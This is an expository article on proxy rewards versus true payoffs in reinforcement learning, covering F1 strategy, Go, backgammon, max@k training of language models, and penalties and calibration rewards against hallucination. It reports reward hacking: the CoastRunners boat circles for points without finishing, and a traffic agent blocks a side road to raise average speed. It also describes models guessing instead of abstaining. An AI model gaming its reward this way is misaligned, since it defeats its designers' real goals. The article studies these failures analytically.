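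*AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy* (Méndez and Thraves, 2026) combines race time, championship points and finishing position in one reward. The agent loses 1 for every second of race time and receives 300 for each championship point. It also receives 150 × (21 − position), so finishing eleventh is worth more than finishing twentieth.

| Study | What the reward counts | Rivals and chance | How the agent was scored |
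|---|---|---|---|
| Fieni and colleagues, single car | Race time | No rivals or random events | Race time |
| Fieni and colleagues, duels | Gap on every lap, bonus for winning | One rival, no random events during the race | Elo rating and race time |
| Thomas and colleagues | Mostly points | Full field, random events | Average position |
| Méndez and Thraves | Race time, points and position | Full field, random events | Average position |

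### Why points favour risk

The points scale is convex in finishing position. Moving up from second to first is worth 7 points, from fourth to third 3 points, from eighth to seventh 2 points, from tenth to ninth 1 point, and from twelfth to eleventh nothing. By Jensen's inequality, more spread around the same average position therefore never lowers a driver's expected points and may raise them. For example, a guaranteed fifth place earns 10 points, while an even chance of first or ninth earns 13.5 on average.

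From fourth to ninth, though, every place is worth exactly 2 points, so average position is a perfect proxy for a driver who always finishes in that range. The range covers many of the likely finishes for a car like Thomas and colleagues'. If all of its finishes had been between fourth and ninth, its lead of 0.30 positions over the fixed strategies would have been worth 0.6 points per race. But the simulation is so random that some finishes must have fallen outside the range, and the averages don't show how many points those were worth. An agent trained on points might even score more than its rivals while having a worse average position.

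Average race time can lead to the wrong decision in a similar way. Under a virtual safety car, all drivers must slow down and cannot overtake, but they lose less time than usual by making a pit stop. Méndez and Thraves estimate that stopping then saves between 6.3 and 12.3 seconds, depending on the circuit. In a hypothetical race, a driver who stops now will finish 5 seconds behind a rival who has already stopped. Waiting would add 3 seconds because of worn tyres, but there is a 20% chance of a virtual safety car, which would save 10 seconds.

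Waiting makes the race 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 second longer on average, so an agent that minimises average time stops now and finishes behind the rival. If the driver waits, he finishes 2 seconds ahead with probability 0.2 and 8 seconds behind otherwise, so a team that cares only about beating the rival should wait.

### A bonus for position can discourage a useful gamble

Méndez and Thraves included the bonus for position because points alone give the agent no feedback about places outside the top ten. However, the bonus can change which strategy is best. The following example illustrates their formula but is not one of their findings, and it assumes equal race times.

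A driver who is certain to finish twelfth scores no points, so the reward is 150 × 9 = 1,350. Suppose a riskier strategy gives a 20% chance of eighth and otherwise leads to sixteenth. Eighth place is worth 300 × 4 + 150 × 13 = 3,150 and sixteenth is worth 150 × 5 = 750, so the expected reward is

$$0.2 \times 3{,}150 + 0.8 \times 750 = 1{,}230.$$

The agent chooses a certain twelfth place, which earns no points, over a gamble that earns 0.8 points on average. It would take the gamble only if the chance of finishing eighth were above 25%, while an agent that maximizes expected points would take it at any chance above zero.

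If this is an error, it is in the curve, because position determines points and the agent knows its position. Whether it is an error depends on the team, because the championship uses finishing places to break ties on points, so a twelfth place can occasionally matter. A designer could keep the feedback and change the agent's preferences less by making the bonus smaller. With a bonus of 15 per place instead of 150, the certain twelfth place scores 135 and the gamble scores 339.

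The race-time part of the reward matters much less. One place outside the points is worth as much as 150 seconds of race time, while a normal pit stop adds about 19 to 30 seconds at the eight circuits in the study. Race time mainly gives the agent feedback on every lap.

Points are themselves a proxy for the final championship position. Méndez and Thraves note that Alpine finished 2024 seven points ahead of Haas, and that sixth place was worth an estimated 8 million dollars more than seventh in 2023. They observe that gaining half a position per race adds up to twelve positions over a 24-race season. That would be worth 24 points to a driver who always finishes between fourth and ninth, but none to one who never gets above eleventh. A team just behind another before the last race also has a threshold payoff, so it might sensibly take a gamble that lowers its expected points.

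### What the racing results can't separate

Méndez and Thraves compared their agents with an optimisation program that minimises race time for a car on its own and replans after every lap. On average over eight circuits, an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, finished 0.33 positions ahead of the program in fully simulated races. In simulations that copied the rivals' pit stops and the safety cars from the actual 2024 races, it finished 0.49 positions ahead.

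This improvement can't all be credited to the reward. The optimisation program has a different objective, but it also has a poorer model of the race, because it ignores rivals and can't anticipate safety cars. The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. In the fully simulated races, agents trained with three other algorithms on the same reward finished behind the program, by averages of 0.16, 0.18 and 0.66 positions. Changing only the algorithm moved the average by up to a whole position, about three times PPO's lead.

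Thomas and colleagues' results show a similar problem. An agent trained only on the Japanese circuit had an average finishing position of 4.45 there, well ahead of the Mercedes model's 6.22. On thirteen other circuits it averaged about 9.3, compared with 5.3 for the Mercedes model. In Abu Dhabi it typically made three pit stops within five laps. Its reward was close to the true payoff, and it did badly because it had never practised on those other tracks, but someone who saw only the results might have blamed the reward.

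Méndez and Thraves also reviewed drivers' decisions in the eight races and scored the alternatives in championship points. A further-trained version of their agent recommended a different decision from the driver's on 28 laps. The difference in expected points was clear on 12 of these. The agent's recommendation was better on 7 of them, by 0.73 points on average, and the driver's decision was better on 5, by 0.23 points. The agent's five mistakes could come from rewarding it for position and race time as well as points, or from imperfect training.

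The review used a tool that avoids part of the problem by simulating the rest of the race 500 times for each possible pit-stop decision and showing the strategist the full distribution of results. In one simulated race in Saudi Arabia, with the agent driving in place of Lando Norris, a safety car came out on lap 7. Changing to medium tyres gave an average of 12.13 points, hard tyres 0.54 fewer, and staying out 2.23 fewer. A team that needed a podium finish could instead choose the option with the highest chance of one. But the agent would still make the later decisions in each simulation according to its original reward, so the tool can underrate a gamble that succeeds only if further gambles follow it.

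None of the four studies trained one agent on average race time and another on a threshold or points payoff, with the same information and algorithm, and then compared them on the true payoff. Méndez and Thraves describe a 2024 thesis by Rebé Martín that tried several rewards based on positions and final outcomes, but they report only which algorithm did best. The closest controlled comparison of trained agents is Moghimi and Ávila Pires's car task, but it concerned a limit on costs, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for a deadline or a race.

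The missing experiment would take fairly little computing time. Méndez and Thraves have published their code and data, and training one PPO agent for one circuit takes them about an hour and a half on four processor cores. Training ten agents on each of eight circuits, once on race time alone and once on points alone, would take about 240 hours on the same hardware. It would be most informative to simulate drivers who usually finish just outside the top ten, because points start at tenth place and a gamble is most likely to help there.

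### Winning margins in Go

Programmers of software that plays the board game Go have come closer to such a comparison. In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, and the size of the margin doesn't matter. In the 2000s, many Go programs chose moves by playing large numbers of partly random games to the end. Programmers found that their programs won more often when they counted how many of these games they won than when they averaged the margin. Both versions measured the points margin, so the improvement came from scoring it with a win-or-lose threshold instead of in proportion to its size. However, this changed how the programs searched for moves, not how they were trained.

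A program that maximises its chance of winning will give up margin to make a win more certain. Suppose one move wins by 3.5 points for certain, while another wins by 30.5 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5 points, for an average margin of 26.4 points. The program chooses the first move and gives up almost 23 points on average. A program that maximises the average margin would choose the second move and lose one game in ten.

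DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, was trained on wins and losses rather than margins. In 2017 it won the first game of its match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Spectators judging by the score could easily have underestimated how safe its lead was.

A threshold payoff also works poorly here. When a program is far ahead or far behind, almost every move has the same estimated chance of winning, so the estimate barely distinguishes good moves from careless ones. This is a particular problem in handicap games, where one player starts with a large advantage. Some programmers temporarily shifted the score that counted as a win so that the simulated games were close again. KataGo, released in 2019, adds a bonus that increases with the margin but gradually levels off.

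Such a bonus has the same purpose as Méndez and Thraves's bonus for position, but a designer can keep it too small to justify a serious risk. If a win is worth 1 and the bonus is never more than 0.05, the risky move in the example is worth at most 0.95, so the program still chooses the certain win.

### The match score in backgammon

In backgammon, a dice game, a player scores 1 point for an ordinary win and 2 for a gammon, a win before the opponent has removed any pieces from the board. This leaves out rarer triple wins and the doubling of stakes. When people play for money, each point is worth the same amount, so maximising average points is the right objective. In a match, the first player to reach a set number of points wins, and points beyond that number are worthless.

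To choose well in a match, a player needs to know the chance of winning from every score. Players look up these chances in a match equity table, which can be calculated backwards from the end of the match, like the on-time probabilities in routing, but using points still needed instead of time left.

Suppose the players are equally good and a quarter of all wins are gammons. If both need 1 point, each has a 50% chance of winning the match. If the leader needs 1 point and the trailer needs 2, the leader wins the match in the next game with probability 0.5. The trailer wins an ordinary game with probability 0.375, which ties the score. The leader's chance of winning the match is therefore 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 68.75%. If both need 2 points, each has a 50% chance by symmetry.

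Suppose a player must choose between two moves. The careful move leads to an ordinary win 70% of the time. The bold move leads to an ordinary win 45% of the time and a gammon 20% of the time. All losses are ordinary. The careful move gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 points on average and the bold move gains 0.45 + 2 × 0.20 − 0.35 = 0.50, so the bold move is better when playing for money. The table gives the chance of winning the match.

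| Points the player needs | Points the opponent needs | Careful move | Bold move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 57.5% | 61.9% |

A player who needs 1 point should make the careful move and one who needs 2 should make the bold move, even though the board position is the same. A program that always maximised average points would choose the wrong move whenever 1 point was enough. Building in a fixed degree of risk aversion would not solve this, because the right level of risk changes with the score.

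TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, estimated the chances of an ordinary win and a gammon for each side separately. A user can therefore change the payoff without retraining the program, by combining the same four probabilities with money stakes or a match equity table. The estimates are based on both sides playing in the style the program learned, so they may be less accurate at match scores that call for a very different style.

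### When the score itself is wrong

The best-known failures of game-playing agents have a different cause. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

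This is an error in what the designers measured. The score doesn't show whether the boat finished, and they needed to measure its progress around the course.

Alexander Pan and colleagues tested such errors more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on faulty proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic response, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of their neural networks or the length of training. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a certain level. Because the researchers chose faulty proxies on purpose and used agents that are small by today's standards, the results don't show how often ordinary designers make such mistakes.

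In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a side road joins a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Larger neural networks learned to block the side road so that the cars already on the motorway could drive fast.

Rewarding average speed in order to shorten journeys can fail partly because journey time is not a linear function of speed, although researchers usually treat the failure as a case of measuring the wrong thing. Suppose ten cars each travel 10 kilometres at a constant speed. If all of them drive at 50 km/h, every journey takes 12 minutes. If nine drive at 60 km/h and the tenth at 5 km/h, the average speed rises to 54.5 km/h, but the average journey takes 21 minutes because the slow car needs two hours. Since each car's speed determines its journey time, a designer could correct this proxy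 by converting speeds into times before averaging them. That would not be enough if the proxy counted only cars on the motorway and left out a car waiting on a side road. The designer would then have to measure the side road too.

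## Evidence from language models that may guess, abstain or try again

Developers often train language models on one payoff and use them under another. In reinforcement learning on maths or programming problems, an automatic check usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training maximises the average share of right answers. But a programmer who can test code automatically may ask for a hundred attempts and keep the best, so a failed attempt does little harm. This programmer needs a model that takes more risks than one that maximises average correctness. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine needs a more cautious model, because a wrong answer may leave them worse off than no answer.

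### When only the best attempt counts

Suppose a safe method almost always scores 0.5 on a programming task, while a risky method scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The safe method is better for a single attempt because it averages about 0.5, against 0.25 for the risky method. If the user keeps the best of three attempts, the risky method succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.578, so its average best score is 0.578, while the safe method's is still about 0.5.

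| Attempts | All safe | All risky | One safe, the rest risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.719 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.763 | 0.842 |

The expected best score among $k$ attempts is called max@k. When each attempt is either right or wrong, it is called pass@k, and if attempts succeed independently with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that always solves half of all questions and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every $k$. A model that has a 40% chance of solving each question on each attempt does worse with one attempt, but its pass@8 is 98%.

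The last column of the table shows that variety has a value of its own. Language models usually draw their attempts independently from the same policy, so they can't reserve one attempt for the safe method. With three such attempts, the best policy picks the risky method about 65% of the time and scores 0.648, which is better than either method alone. Under expected utility, a random mixture of two policies never beats both, so no payoff curve applied to single attempts can reproduce this preference. For independent attempts, max@k is a measure of risk that works in the opposite direction to CVaR:

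$$\text{max@}k = \int_0^1 k\,u^{k-1}\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du.$$

It averages the quantiles of a single attempt's return $G$ and gives the best ones the most weight.

### What the model has to remember between attempts

If the model makes its attempts one after another, it can adjust to earlier results. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study how much this helps. In their example there are two attempts, and the safe method fails with a small probability $\gamma$ (here not a discount factor). The best plan that ignores results uses each method once and scores

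$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12(1-\gamma) = \tfrac58 - \tfrac38\gamma.$$

A better plan starts with the safe method. If it works, the second attempt can only improve the result, so the model takes the risk. If it fails, the model tries the safe method again. This plan scores

$$(1-\gamma)\tfrac58 + \gamma\,\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2} = \tfrac58 - \tfrac18\gamma - \tfrac12\gamma^2.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the scores are 0.5875 and 0.6075. (The paper prints the last term as $\gamma^2$ instead of $\gamma^2/2$, but the adaptive plan is still better for small $\gamma$.)

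Poiani and colleagues prove that the model needs to track only its current situation, the number of attempts and steps left, the best score from earlier attempts, and the score so far in the current one. Tracking the two scores is a form of state augmentation that uses two running numbers instead of one.

The model's best choice can depend on both its current score and its earlier best. Suppose that on the last attempt it can take a safe step that adds 0.5 to its current score, or a risky step that adds 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise adds nothing. If the current score is 1 and the earlier best is 0.5, the safe step gives 1.5 and the risky step averages 1.25, so the model should take the safe step. If the current score is still 1 but the earlier best is 1.5, the safe step gains nothing, while the risky step raises the expected best to 1.625. If the earlier best is 0.5 but the current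 score is 0, the safe step gains nothing, so the model should take the risky step.

Poiani and colleagues also construct tasks in which, for large $k$, the best policy with memory scores about 1.24 times as much as the best one without. The policy without memory can still use a different plan for each numbered attempt. These tasks are designed to expose the loss from having no memory, so the loss in ordinary programming or maths problems could be much smaller.

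Learning also takes more data, because the number of samples needed for a given precision grows in proportion to $k$. Poiani and colleagues give an algorithm that matches this rate when the required precision is high. With 100 attempts, a method that succeeds 1% of the time solves the task with probability 63.4%, and one that succeeds 1.1% of the time does so with probability 66.9%. To choose between them, the learner has to distinguish 1% from 1.1%, but even after 10,000 trials of each method, the standard error of each estimated rate is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the difference between the rates.

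These results apply to environments with a limited number of states, in which the learner can sample any state and action. They don't establish how many examples a language model needs, since a language model can generalise from one problem to another. But they suggest that parallel, independent attempts waste information that a model could use if it saw its earlier scores.

### How training on the best attempt works

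In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) train a language model on max@k by changing the reward of each answer. The model writes $n$ answers to a question. For every group of $k$ answers, the algorithm credits each member with the group's best score.

Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and $k$ is 2. Each answer belongs to three pairs. The best scores in those pairs add up to 1.5 for each wrong answer, 2 for the half-right answer and 3 for the right one, for an average of 2. Common training algorithms make answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, so the half-right answer is now made neither more nor less likely. Under the original scores, it was above the average of 0.375, so training would have made it more likely.

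When answers are only right or wrong, this calculation has a simple formula. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, derived it, and *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) restates it. If $N_{\text{neg}}$ of $N$ answers are wrong, the average reward of a group of $k$ is

$$\bar R = 1 - \binom{N_{\text{neg}}}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

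When pass@k training scores eight answers in groups of four ($k = 4$), a single right answer appears in half of all groups, and training pushes towards it with a strength of 1.00. If four answers are right, the push towards each falls to 0.12. The corresponding strengths in ordinary training would be 2.65 and 1.00, so pass@k training concentrates much more on questions the model rarely solves. Once five of the eight answers are right, every group contains at least one and the question no longer contributes to training, although a user who gets one attempt may still see a wrong answer three times in eight.

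### What the experiments found

Bagirov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small programming model, on 2,490 problems from CodeContests. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. The model wrote eight answers per problem in training, but the evaluation took the best of up to 128. The table compares max@k training with ordinary training that also reused each batch of answers for three updates.

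| Training | CodeContests, one attempt | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary, one pass through the data | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
| max@k, one pass | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

The CodeContests results fit the theory. Ordinary training improved single attempts but slightly lowered the best of 128, while max@k training lost 3.1 points on single attempts and gained 1.7 on the best of 128. Bagirov and colleagues attribute the loss under ordinary training to the model's answers becoming more confident and less varied. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of problems, max@k training scored only 0.8 points higher than ordinary training after one pass, and four passes of ordinary training scored higher than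 either.

The study's largest gain, 3.7 percentage points, is over rival methods for best-of-$k$ training, not over ordinary training. It comes from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, where the new method raised the best-of-128 score to 0.710. Two rival methods had exactly the same objective and differed only in how they reduced random noise in the updates, yet they scored 0.484 and 0.673. The untrained model scored 0.619, so training on a correct objective can make a model worse if the method estimates that objective badly.

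Bagirov and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for programs that passed every test and 0 for all others, which is the true payoff for someone who needs a working program. Training with this reward lowered the share of CodeContests problems that the model fully solved at the first attempt from 21.1% to 9.2%, while a reward for partial success raised it to 25.7%. Partial credit describes what the user wants less accurately, but it gave the model more to learn from. Results from one training setup can't establish that all-or-nothing rewards usually do this badly, especially since they are commonly used to train reasoning models.

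Other experiments differ on whether training for multiple attempts has to reduce single-attempt performance. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. They argue that an ordinary reward leads a model to converge too early on conservative answers. In their experiment, pass@k training kept the model exploring, and its scores in later training overtook those of a model trained only in the ordinary way. On this view, pass@k training is a useful early stage even for a user who wants one good answer. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that ordinary training already performed well on both pass@1 and pass@4. Training with an unbiased estimate of the best-of-$k$ objective earned more reward but led to slightly worse evaluation results.

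The case for max@k training also depends on a reliable way to pick the best attempt. If the tests are weak, the program chosen from 128 attempts may pass them without working properly, just as an answer can score well by exploiting errors in a learned reward model. Someone without tests gets only the first attempt, and in the CodeContests experiment first attempts were worse after max@k training than after ordinary training.

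A fair comparison would give ordinary and max@k training the same starting model and the same total number of generated answers, repeat each training run several times, and plot the scores for every $k$ from 1 to 128. It should also test the ordinary model at a higher temperature, a setting that makes outputs more varied, because this might restore some of the lost variety without further training. If the curves cross only at 60 attempts, ordinary training would be better for a user limited to ten. Testing a third model that sees its earlier scores would show how much of Poiani and colleagues' theoretical gain is achieved in practice.

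### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Average correctness rewards guessing even when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this metric encourages hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of about 1/365.

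Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates. They also reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive to guess can affect a model even if its training reward is different.

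Grading is only part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation. They prove that learning to imitate text, before any reinforcement learning, already causes a model to make errors about facts that follow no pattern. For example, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Although a better grading rule can't supply the missing facts, it can reward the model for abstaining instead of inventing them.

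Applying a nonlinear function to the right-or-wrong score wouldn't help, because abstaining and answering wrongly get the same score but differ in value. The grader has to record abstention as a separate outcome. In the programming example, each attempt is scored correctly, and the mistake is averaging the scores when only the best attempt counts.

### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, silence scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-L$. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if

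$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the designer sets $t = L/(1+L)$ and solves for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, one with a 75% chance has an expected score of 0, and one with a 90% chance has an expected score of 0.6. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would make answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 67%. A follow-up in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the correct penalty of 3.

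Designers can work out the threshold for other uneven scores in the same way. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* trains a model to check answers, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, −0.3 for rejecting a right answer and −0.8 for accepting a wrong one. Accepting has the higher expected reward when the answer's chance of being right is above 58%.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each question. An evaluator who penalises errors without telling the model can't fairly compare a model that guesses readily with one that often abstains, because either could suit some users. If the question states the penalty, a single model can guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high.

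The *Nature* study tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. It also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

Without a stated penalty, this check lowered accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Since that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, wrong answers must have fallen by about two thirds, from about 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

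Stating a penalty of 1 in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check, and from 0.28 to 0.30 with it. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough.

This experiment changed only the instructions and the grading, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from training with the penalty. Such training could also be difficult. If a model is right 40% of the time and cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its best policy under a penalty of 3 is to always abstain, and it then gets no feedback on its answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training on randomly drawn thresholds as unstable and looks for an alternative.

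A more basic objection is that users rarely say how serious an error would be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A wrong guess about an acronym usually matters less than a wrong load limit for a lift. An evaluation that always states the penalty doesn't test whether a model can estimate how serious an error would be when the user doesn't say.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The designer can avoid choosing a threshold by training the model to report how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

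$$c - (q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that forecasters have used since 1950. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model therefore earns most by reporting $q = p$. It then earns $p^2$ on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other rewards for honest confidence don't encourage that choice. If the designer replaced the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − ln 2 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

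*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* derives the same reward from the threshold penalty. Multiplying the scores by $1-t$ gives a right answer $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$. If the user accepts the answer whenever $q$ is at least $t$, and every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a right answer earns $q - q^2/2$ on average and a wrong one $-q^2/2$. These are half of Damani and colleagues' rewards. Training on calibrated confidence is therefore equivalent to training for a user whose threshold the designer doesn't know. A designer who knows more can give some thresholds extra weight, such as those near 0 for exams or near 1 for users who can't tolerate errors.

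Damani and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the remaining text often left the answer uncertain. A separate experiment used 15,000 maths problems. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers at that confidence.

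| Training data and reward | Accuracy, same kind of task | Calibration error, same kind of task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

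On its training tasks, the model became much better calibrated with the new reward and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The reward seems to explain most of the improvement in calibration. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty after answering each HotpotQA question and before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

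Calibration is less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where the average gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy is large for a user who wants to accept only answers with confidence above 75%. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. A version first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis had the lowest calibration error after maths training, at 0.08 on maths and 0.18 on other tasks. However, its accuracy on those other tasks was 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

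Good calibration isn't enough for deciding when to abstain. A model that gave 73% confidence on every maths problem, and was right 73% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one measures this ability, with 0.5 meaning chance. On maths, it was 0.67 for the model trained on the new reward and 0.78 for a separate model that learned to predict when the ordinary model was right. Both had a calibration error of 0.10, but using the separate model means running two large models. On HotpotQA, the new reward did slightly better, with 0.69 against 0.66.

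Calibrated confidence can also help a user who can sample several answers but can't check them. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question repeatedly and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority vote or the single most confident answer.

### Measuring the value of abstention

Accuracy and calibration error don't measure how much a user gains. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as would a model that claimed near certainty about every answer. If it did claim that, a user who accepts answers with at least 0.75 confidence, gaining 1 point for each right answer and losing 3 for each wrong one, would accept everything and score 0.63 − 0.37 × 3 = −0.48 per question. A perfectly calibrated model could avoid this loss, as could a model that never answered,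 which would score zero.

A more useful test would compare four versions of one model on the same questions: one with ordinary training, one with a separate confidence predictor added, one trained with penalties for wrong answers stated in the question, and one trained to give calibrated confidence. Researchers would score all four at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Damani and colleagues have already trained three of these versions, so most of the remaining work is to train the version with stated penalties and calculate the scores. If calibrated training doesn't score clearly higher than both always abstaining and using the separate predictor at the higher penalties, its lower calibration error is of little use to someone who needs to avoid mistakes.

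## Whether training on average reward produces a risk-neutral agent

Training on average reward may not produce a risk-neutral agent, because the learning method and the environment can both change the agent's attitude to risk. All four views of the proxy problem depend on the assumption that the training objective determines this attitude. A developer makes a similar assumption when they penalise wrong answers in training and expect the model to become as cautious as the penalty implies.

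### Copying lucky episodes

Suppose an agent can choose a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, or a safe action that always pays 5. The gamble's mean payoff is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. One simple way to train the agent is to record many episodes, keep those with the highest return and copy the actions in them. Only the gamble can pay 10, so the agent learns to gamble every time. If the recorded episodes used each action half the time, this training lowers the mean return from −1.5 to −8.

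*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that a popular family of methods has this weakness. One example is the Decision Transformer, a neural network trained on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the current state and the return the episode went on to achieve. The designer then specifies a high return, and the agent takes the predicted action.

In Paster and colleagues' example, three actions appear equally often in the records. The safe one always returns 1, one gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the other gamble never returns exactly 1. Two thirds of the episodes that returned 1 therefore used the safe action, and one third used the first gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions and averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the proportions are already correct.

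Paster and colleagues prove that such an agent can reliably achieve a requested result only if chance events are as likely in the episodes with that result as in all episodes with the same actions. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups and penalises any grouping that helps to predict what the environment will do next. This puts lucky and unlucky episodes with similar actions in the same group, and the agent learns from the group's average return. The table gives the best average scores over three training runs, where 1 is the highest possible expected return.

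| Task | Copying by the episode's own return | CQL, which estimates expected returns | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random element in the opponent's play | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the gambling task, the designer has the same aim for all three methods, so the learning method alone explains why one agent gambles. ESPER makes the agent pursue the average return again, so a designer with a deadline would still have to include it in the return.

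### When copying success improves a policy

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies a version with a yes-or-no criterion: keep the episodes that succeeded and imitate them. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the episodes and $Q(a)$ is the probability of success after action $a$, imitation gives

$$\pi_+(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_0(a')\,Q(a')}.$$

Suppose travellers with a 35-minute deadline take the road and the 32-minute train equally often. Those who take the road arrive on time 80% of the time and those who take the train always do, so 90% of trips succeed. Trains make up 55.6% of the successful trips, and an agent that copies the choices made in those trips arrives on time 91.1% of the time.

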